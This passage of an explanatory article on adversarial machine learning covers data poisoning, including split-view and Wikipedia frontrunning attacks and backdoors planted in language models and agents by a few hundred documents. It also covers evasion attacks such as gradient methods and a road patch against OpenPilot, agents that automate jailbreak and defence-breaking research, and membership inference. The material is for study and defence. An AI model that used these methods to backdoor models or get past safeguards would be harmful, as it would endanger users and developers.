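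A downloaded model file may also contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it, but that is ordinary malware and requires no learning.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without handing over their data. A phone keyboard might learn this way from what its users type. In each round, a server sends out the current parameters *w*, each of *n* participants computes an update *u* on its own data, and the server averages the updates:

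*w*ₙₑw = *w* + (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

Since the server has no access to the training data, it cannot filter them. A malicious participant can train on poisoned data, or skip training and send any update. If he wants the shared model to have parameters *v*, he can send roughly *n*(*v* − *w*). The server divides this update by *n*, which moves the model most of the way to *v* if the honest updates are small.

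Such an update is enormous, so a server can look for it. Robust aggregation replaces the average with something that outliers influence less, such as the median of each parameter, or discards updates that are far from the rest. Attackers responded by adding the defence to their own optimisation problem and looking for the most harmful update that still lies within the normal spread of honest ones. Honest updates vary because participants' data differ, which makes a harmful update easier to disguise. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that motivated adversaries can get past these defences. Limiting the size of each update and adding noise helps somewhat, but usually reduces accuracy.

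An attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the participants to ruin the shared model's accuracy. Planting a backdoor takes fewer, but the backdoor tends to fade once the malicious participants stop taking part, unless they have placed it in parameters that honest participants' training rarely changes.

### Getting poison into web-scale data

Most of this research assumed that attackers could somehow get their examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how attackers would do this.

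An attacker can poison some large image datasets by buying expired domains that they link to. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and users download the images from those addresses. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users download, while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning and calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few domains from several datasets and, without serving any poisoned images, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have corrupted.

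They also tested such an attack on a private copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They selected these images from domains costing up to $1,000 in total, so the often-cited $60 is the price of a share of the data, not of the attack they tested.

Their other attack, frontrunning, uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but model builders train on periodic snapshots that keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before its turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated from edit histories that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves and expected account blocks and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

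Maintainers of image lists can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Six datasets adopted this. It stops the domain attack completely, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Wikipedia could delay the release of a snapshot by a day to allow for corrections, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither fix suits a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original and no editors.

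Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the domain attack and found none.

### How many documents does a language model need?

Researchers used to describe how much data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training set. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, larger models should be safer, since they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025).

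The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of a piece of normal text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

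The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

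This is strong evidence against the idea that more clean data dilutes poison, but weaker evidence about what an attacker can do to a commercial chatbot, because gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the language to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any poisoned documents into the training set, rather than the number required.

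Summaries can easily omit these conditions. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that 250 documents "suffice to backdoor models" and gives the $60 figure a few sentences later. Its summary does not mention that the backdoor produced gibberish, and the $60 figure was for images.

### What the follow-ups found

Fine-tuning studies also support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that it took about 50 poisoned examples to make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts through other software. In 161 runs, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.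 The two studies measured success differently, but 250 examples is clearly not a general threshold.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used stored web pages to simulate poisoning training data through comments on ordinary pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering for quality and language. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the final data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents there would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is a large amount of spam but feasible with automated tools.

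The planted comments praised one brand over another, for example Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points. Instruction training on clean data reduced the increase to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when a file path contained the word "anthropic". With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did on 13.1%.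 The risk in a single use is therefore lower than these figures suggest. Ordinary tests of ability showed no difference from a clean model.

That 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. So it remains unproven that a few hundred documents could reliably plant a harmful action that survives later training.

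Larger models kept more of the poison in one study and less in the other. The reason is unclear, but the form of the poison may matter. Hu and colleagues had most success with documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as though describing how a system works. Sample conversations showing the same behaviour reached only 3.2% in the largest model. The planted comments in Graf and colleagues' study were questions with answers, which are closer in form to the less effective sample conversations.

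### Why filtering is hard

If a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned documents can affect a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them among billions. Hu and colleagues note that their most effective poison was ordinary prose with an ordinary trigger, which gives a filter little to detect. Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance instead, by stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. These measures would not stop an attacker who owns the page.

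Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a further problem with checking examples one at a time. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting training examples contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

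The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on them alone does not link the odd behaviour to the name. Clean lists without the name supply the contrast. The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start out identical. But the effect also appeared in a small digit classifier trained with mislabelled images, where adding 9,000 clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. The clean data produced the effect only when it resembled the poisoned data in task and format. A defender who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore find the batch harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

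Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. *SilentCall* offers some support for this. Its detectors caught every attack in a test of about 10,000 calls, with a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, and it found that a backdoor trained with too little clean data was easy to catch without knowing the trigger. Those figures are for one family of attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detectors might evade them.

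## What can an attacker do by altering the inputs to a finished model?

A spammer who cannot influence a filter's training can still change his messages to get past it. Researchers call this evasion, and they call the altered input an adversarial example. Spammers used to find effective changes by trial and error, but an attacker with access to a model, or even a rough copy of it, can calculate them.

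### Small changes that add up

Let *f* be the model, *x* an input with the correct label *y*, and δ the change the attacker adds. In the most common formulation he solves

maximise ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x* + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

ℓ is the same loss that training tries to make small, and ε limits the size of the change δ. (These are not the ε and δ of the learning guarantee.) Researchers measure size in several ways, including the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature, and the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The limit is a rough substitute for the real requirement that a person should still recognise the input for what it is. The attacker can also look for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer, or for one that produces a particular wrong answer.

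Suppose the owner of the spam filter adds a model that checks attached pictures. Each picture has 1,000 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and a constant, and blocks the message if the total is positive. One advert scores +1.5. The spammer darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.04 and brightens all the others by 0.04. Each change lowers the score by 0.002, so together they lower it by 2.0, to −0.5, and the advert gets through. A change of 0.04 is about ten of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

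Moving each pixel up or down by 0.04 at random would typically have changed the score by only about 0.06, because most of the effects would have cancelled out. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail under attack. The number of features also matters: the same attack with ten pixels would shift the score by only 0.02. In general, the attacker can shift a linear score by ε Σ|*w*ᵢ|, where the *w*ᵢ are the weights, so many small weights are enough to make a model fragile.

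### Following the gradient

Against a linear model the spammer needs only the signs of the weights. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but it has a local equivalent, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes it in much the same way as it computes the updates during training. The fast gradient sign method makes a single move:

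δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)))

On a two-class linear model, this one-step attack is the best possible under an L∞ limit. On a network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the picture back if it moves further than ε from the original. Vassilev and colleagues also describe universal perturbations. Each is a single pattern that causes errors on most pictures an attacker adds it to, and it works on networks with different designs.

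Sound is about as easy to attack as pictures. Carlini and Wagner made a speech recogniser transcribe recordings as whatever text they chose, with changes so slight that the recordings sounded almost the same. Text and software are harder to attack, because an attacker can't change a word by a small percentage, and a virus must still run after it is altered. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which methods borrowed from images produced inputs that could not exist. Attackers in these fields have to search only among valid inputs.

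### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker who can only send queries can estimate the gradient if the service returns scores. In the example above, one query for the original picture and one for each altered pixel would reveal all 1,000 weights. A large photograph would take too many queries this way, so practical methods change many pixels at once in random directions. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the picture he wants to disguise, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

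As with poisoning, an attacker can also develop the altered inputs on a substitute model and hope that they fool the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained models on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later the service gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could see the classifier's answers but not its design or parameters.

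Papernot and colleagues then acted as the attacker, starting with 150 other digits. They had MetaMind label these and trained a substitute model on the results. Next they altered each image in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, had MetaMind label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the number of images. After six rounds the substitute classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, which is poor for this task. But when they used it to alter 10,000 digits with the fast gradient sign method, MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad, the substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits.

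Those attacks used ε = 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. People can still read such digits, but the change is much larger than in the spam example. Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on models that Amazon and Google had trained for them and reached error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively. The substitutes were logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that Amazon's service also used logistic regression, which probably helped. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) adds that customers were meant to train the Google service on their own data, whereas Cloud Vision, which the 2018 paper attacked through queries, was ready-made. The 2016 result, which surveys often cite as an attack on commercial services, was an attack on digit classifiers that the researchers had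 ordered from those services a decade ago.

The linear example helps to explain why such a poor copy is good enough. If the spammer's substitute has the right sign for 90% of the weights, 900 pixels push the score his way and 100 push it back. The total shift is 1.6, which still exceeds the advert's 1.5. With 75% of the signs right, the shift is only 1.0, and he would have to change each pixel by more than 0.06. A substitute can therefore be quite inaccurate and still work, though the attacker usually has to make a larger change to compensate.

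Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the targets. They also tried nine network designs as substitutes for a target they had trained themselves, and concluded that the choice of design had a limited effect, although the share of altered digits that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%, and a substitute with the target's own design did best. It is less clear why separately trained models resemble each other. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues mention for adversarial examples is that models rely on features that predict the label but do not match human perception. If so, models trained on similar data could easily pick up the same features.

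Attacks transfer even more easily between products that share components. Chen and Babar cite a study which found that more than 87% of Android apps built on TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones, were structurally similar to one another. An adversarial attack worked on all ten apps chosen to represent them.

### A patch on the road

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could set every pixel. In the physical world, his change has to work when a camera captures it at distances, angles and light levels he doesn't control. Researchers had already fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and sign classifiers with black and white stickers. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) then used a dirty-looking patch on the road surface to attack lane centring in OpenPilot, an open-source system that people can install in ordinary cars.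 Lane centring is a driver-assistance feature that finds the lane lines in a camera picture and steers the car between them.

One wrong frame at 45 miles per hour moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. The patch therefore has to work on frame after frame, and what the camera captures in each one depends on where earlier errors have steered the car. To account for this, Sato and colleagues simulated the car's motion and redrew the camera pictures to match while they optimised the patch. They could not get usable gradients from the steering calculation, so they optimised the patch to bend the detected lane lines. To disguise the patch, they allowed only grey stains darker than the lane markings and left the markings unchanged.

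Sato and colleagues built 80 scenarios from 40 recorded drives and drew the patches into the recordings digitally. An attack counted as a success if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. The car had to move sideways 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. Patches 24 to 36 metres long succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average. A 12-metre patch succeeded in 66%. A patch of the same length optimised on single frames, without the simulated motion, never succeeded.

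Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed the real camera device at the printout. It produced a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with the intended 23.4. In a driving simulator, the car crashed in every run. They also used a real Toyota Camry, but fed the effect of the attack directly into the software behind the camera. The car hit cardboard boxes in all ten trials, even though its automatic emergency braking was on. No car drove over a real patch in this research, but together the tests make a full attack plausible because each covers a different part of it.

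The attacker would need to lay the patch and have full knowledge of the system, which they could get by buying or renting the same model of car. Sato and colleagues estimated that two people could place each section of the patch in five to ten seconds, and that eight sections could achieve a 93.8% success rate. These findings are for OpenPilot as it stood in 2020, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for cars on sale now.

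### Training on attacks, and proving that they fail

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. It looks for the model with the lowest loss after an attacker has altered every example:

minimise, over *f* in Ω, the sum Σ max ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x* + δ)), where each maximum is over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Developers run an attack such as PGD against the current model, update it on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and repeat. If the attack takes ten steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Training against a stronger attack generally makes the model more robust.

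Adversarial training usually also makes a model less accurate on clean pictures. For a linear model, this is because the attacker can always subtract ε Σ|*w*ᵢ| from the margin by which the model is right. Adversarial training therefore favours a model that relies on a few strong features and gives up thousands of weak ones that are useful when nobody is attacking.

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since a better attack may come along. Randomised smoothing does offer one. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input, classifies it, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose that answer appears with probability at least *p*, where *p* is greater than one half. Then no change with an L2 length below

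*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed model's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The intuition is that a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot turn a large majority into a minority. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is about 0.58. The spammer's change to his advert had an L2 length of 0.04 × √1000, or about 1.26, so this guarantee would not have covered it.

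More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The defender also has to run the model many times for each input and can only estimate *p*, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Some inputs produce no clear majority and so get no certificate. Formal verification avoids sampling by proving properties of the network itself, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it requires a lot of computation and can handle only networks of limited size and certain types.

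Many defenders have tried to protect a model without changing it by adding a second classifier that rejects suspicious images. But an attacker who takes this detector into account can search for a change that makes the model misclassify an image while keeping the detector's score low. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods, and later work cited by Vassilev and colleagues showed that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

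### Defences that failed

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model classifies the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Adversarial examples still exist, but gradient-based attacks, the standard way of finding them, no longer work. Researchers call this gradient masking, and in 2018 Athalye and others found it in several published defences. Their attack ran the picture through the defence as usual but replaced the rounding, or whichever step blocked the gradient, with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can treat the step's output as equal to its input.

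Two years later Tramèr and others circumvented 13 more defences, mostly by working out what each one relied on and designing an attack to target it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 study broke eight defences, and that later analysis found more than thirty peer-reviewed defences ineffective. It adds that breaking a single defence is no longer enough for a research paper.

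The main rule that followed is that anyone proposing a defence must test it against adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of how the defence works, and not only against well-known attacks. An evaluator can also check whether an attack is working properly. An attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. An attack with full knowledge of the system should also do at least as well as one that only sends queries.

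Adaptive evaluation is slow and hard to standardise, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, instead runs the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model. It restricts which kinds of model can enter so that the suite's results are meaningful. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses only queries to the model and so does not depend on gradients. The resulting score is an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack could only lower it.

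The leaderboard's 2020 table shows how misleading the original evaluations could be. Under attack, an ordinary network fell from 94.78% accuracy to 0.00%, and a defence presented at a leading machine-learning conference that year fell from 93.79% to 0.26%. The adversarially trained model that Madry and others published in 2018 kept 44.04%. Ordinary models are still not robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so it used a gentler test that could still show differences between models.

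### How robust are the best models?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Pictures and limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, clean |
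|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On the first line, the best score under attack improved from 44% in 2018 to about 66% in late 2020 and is now 75%, though the newest entry dates from 2024. The same technique, *MeanSparse* (2024), leads all four categories. It adds a step after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. On ImageNet, this raised an existing model's score from 59.56% to 62.12%.

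The last column somewhat overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Bunzel tried to separate the two effects by comparing models with the same architecture. Where he could find an exact match, robust models were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures, depending on the category. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably decide that robustness isn't worth that loss of accuracy.

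Perfect accuracy under attack may also be the wrong standard. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated from trends in data and computing power that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures would level off near 90%. People scored about the same in a small test, because roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer looked like its original label. Reaching even human level with the methods and leading AI chips of the time would have taken about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 chips.

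### Can AI systems do the testing?

If adaptive evaluation needs an expert for every defence, it will always lag behind the supply of new defences. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents could do this evaluation. The agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that defeat the defence. To collect realistic cases, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course.

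In the final version of the study, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet 13%. Much of the difficulty seems to come from messy research code, and agents have become much better at software since then, so the 37% is best read as a minimum for what an attacker or evaluator could automate today.

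Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents produced algorithms that beat all the published ones at making language models break their rules or follow planted instructions. They did much worse without the library, so they were mostly improving on human ideas.

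This matters because automated attacks on language models had been weaker than expected. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that simple gradient methods broke image defences far better than any person could by hand, and that researchers expected the same to happen with text. But the automated attacks on text were slow and expensive, and skilled people routinely beat them. *Claudini* compares its algorithms only with other algorithms, so it doesn't show whether agents now outperform those people.

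### Do real attackers work like this?

Attackers alter inputs outside the laboratory too, although critics often object that nobody there computes gradients to change a picture by 8/255. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake sites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. People trying to cheat face recognition have used masks and wigs.

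The phishing evidence is incomplete, however, because the researchers looked only at pages about which the detector was unsure. They would have missed any carefully optimised page that the detector confidently accepted as genuine. Still, an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to use a more sophisticated method.

Defenders of the research reply that white-box attacks are meant to measure the worst case, and that a defence tested only against today's low-effort attacks may fail against more determined attackers later. This is a good argument for adaptive testing but a weaker one for studying small perturbations, because real attackers aren't limited to changes of up to 8/255. Cropping a picture or putting on a wig changes many pixels by far more than that, so a model could be perfectly robust by the benchmark's definition and still be fooled by either. The road patch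 is an intermediate case, because Sato and colleagues used the same kind of optimisation but limited the patch to what could pass for dirt. A company testing its own system would do better to copy that approach and start from the changes its attackers could actually make.

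## What can an attacker learn by querying a model?

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can learn about its training data, and can sometimes rebuild the model. Suppose the merchant's rival offers his spam filter to other businesses as an online service that returns the probability that a message is spam. The merchant has a supplier's confidential price offer and wants to know whether the rival received it too. If the filter was trained on that message, then the rival received it.

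An attacker can use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that membership alone can be sensitive, for instance when the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. Other people use the same tests to look for copyrighted books in a language model's training data, or to check whether exam questions leaked into it.

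### From one threshold to many shadow models

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it trains on. In the simplest attack, by Yeom and others, the attacker therefore checks whether the record's loss is below a fixed threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. If the filter gives the price offer a 98% chance of being legitimate, the loss is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, which looks low. But the loss may be low only because the offer is an easy message that any decent filter would get right.

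Shokri and others tackled this problem in 2017 with shadow models, which are the attacker's own imitations of the target. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's and trains many shadow models on different parts of it.
2. He runs records through the shadow models and notes their outputs. He knows which records each one trained on, so he can label every output "member" or "non-member".
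3. He trains a second classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. He sends the record he cares about to the real target and gives the answer to this classifier.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Shokri's group with introducing membership inference, though Vassilev and colleagues trace it to earlier work on genetic data. The Shokri group's method can require thousands of shadow models, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, it is about as precise as the simple threshold when false alarms must be rare.

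The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses fewer shadow models and asks a narrower question about each record. The merchant trains some filters with the price offer and some without it, and records the log-odds *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) that each gives to the correct label. He fits a normal curve to each group and compares how well the two curves explain the target's answer:

Λ = *N*(*s*; μ₁, σ₁²) / *N*(*s*; μ₀, σ₀²)

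Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds for filters that trained on the offer, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for filters that did not. Suppose the means are 4.0 and 2.5, and both standard deviations are 0.5. If the target's log-odds are 3.9, Λ is about 49, which is strong evidence that it trained on the offer. For an easy message, both means might be 4.0. Λ would then be 1, and log-odds of 3.9 would not help the attacker determine whether the target trained on the message.

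### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose the merchant has 10,000 messages to check, and 100 of them were in the training data. One test flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members. Another flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the first test is right 60% of the time and the second about 55%, but the second is more useful for the merchant's messages. There, the first test flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only about 1.5% of its flags are right. The second flags 10 members and about 10 non-members, so about half of its flags are right.

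If an attack can identify a few people in the training data with near certainty, the model has a privacy problem even if the attack is no better than guessing for everyone else. Researchers therefore now often report the true-positive rate (the share of training-set members a test catches) at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

Many papers still report the area under the curve, or AUC, which averages over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC can rise without any improvement in the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the same text twice. The attack's AUC rose from 0.628 after the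 first pass to 0.744 after the second, but its true-positive rate at those low false-positive rates did not improve.

### What membership tests on language models measure

Few attackers could afford to train even one imitation of a large language model, let alone a hundred. Hayes and colleagues did it on a smaller scale to see how well the strongest attack could work. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them as references in each main experiment. When the target was trained only once on each text, as is common in large training runs, and on the recommended amount of text for its size (about 20 tokens per parameter), the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters.

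Attacks that use no reference models, and so need less computation, had earlier produced AUCs of around 0.8 on much larger language models. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that such results could come from differences between the members and non-members in the test data. One popular dataset, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A classifier that looked only at which words a page contained, and never queried a language model, identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Checking only the latest date mentioned on the page identified 52.3%, while the best published attack identified 43.2%.

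Das and colleagues beat the published attacks in this way on all eight datasets they tested, including some whose creators had tried to match members and non-members. The published attacks may have detected some real membership, but these datasets can't be used to confirm it, because old pages differ from new ones whether or not a model was trained on them.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test using OLMo 2, a language model whose training data are public. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. They also removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier given only the words then did no better than chance. Of 18 membership tests, two tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of these is among the oldest and simplest. It compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary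 compression program can shrink it, which takes little computation and allows for text that is easy to predict.

When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members to non-members, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression test by 0.31. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct the older results.

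The one large exception to these weak results was a collection of school mathematics problems, on which the five best tests had an average AUC of 0.97 against the largest OLMo 2 model. Forum posts and web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text, and the number of times the model had seen each example did not explain the difference. A low average AUC therefore gives the owner of a particular dataset little reassurance that its examples cannot be detected. Tests with a low average AUC are also a poor basis for accusing a company of training on a particular book, unless the accuser has comparable books that the company certainly did not use.

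### Reconstructing records and describing groups

An attacker who doesn't already have the record can use model inversion. For example, if a face recogniser returns a confidence score for each employee, the attacker can start from a grey image and keep changing it to raise the score for one name. This is similar to evasion, but with no limit on how much the image may change. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the result resembles the training images of that class but is not a copy of any of them. A resemblance may be all the attacker needs when each class is one person, whereas inverting a "spam" class produces something like a typical advert.

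Reconstructing training data exactly usually requires more access than querying the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite one attack that recovers a training record when the attacker knows all the others, and another that uses the parameters of a small classifier.

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn about the dataset as a whole. The merchant might want to know what share of his rival's mail is complaints. He can train one group of shadow filters on mail with 5% complaints and another on mail with 20%, find queries that the two groups answer differently, and send those queries to the real filter. This doesn't reveal any individual's record, but a business may well care more about such a figure than about any single message. The attack is stronger if the attacker can also poison the training data by adding his own examples. Researchers have designed a poisoning attack that recovers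 the exact share.

### Text that a model repeats

Language models can go further and reproduce passages of their training data word for word. In 2021 Carlini and others, whose work Wang and Luan cite, showed that an attacker can turn this kind of extraction into a membership problem. He has the model generate a large amount of text, then uses a membership test to pick out the passages that it probably memorised. (An attacker can also use prompt injection to make a chatbot leak private documents, but those documents need never have been in the training data.)

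Texts that are easy to identify as members are not necessarily easy to extract, though. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members for one of their models, and 713 really were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability *q* that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

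For the most exposed training text, the chance of extracting it in one attempt (*q*) was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. That model was small and was trained on each text only once. Larger models do memorise text. Das and colleagues describe a dataset made from books that earlier researchers had shown GPT-3 had memorised.

### Three queries that copy a model

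The other target is the model itself. In 2016 Tramèr and others copied several kinds of model from online services by treating the answers as equations. Logistic regression shows how this works. Suppose a filter uses two features: *x*₁ is 1 if the message contains a link, and *x*₂ is 1 if the recipient has written to the sender before. The filter computes

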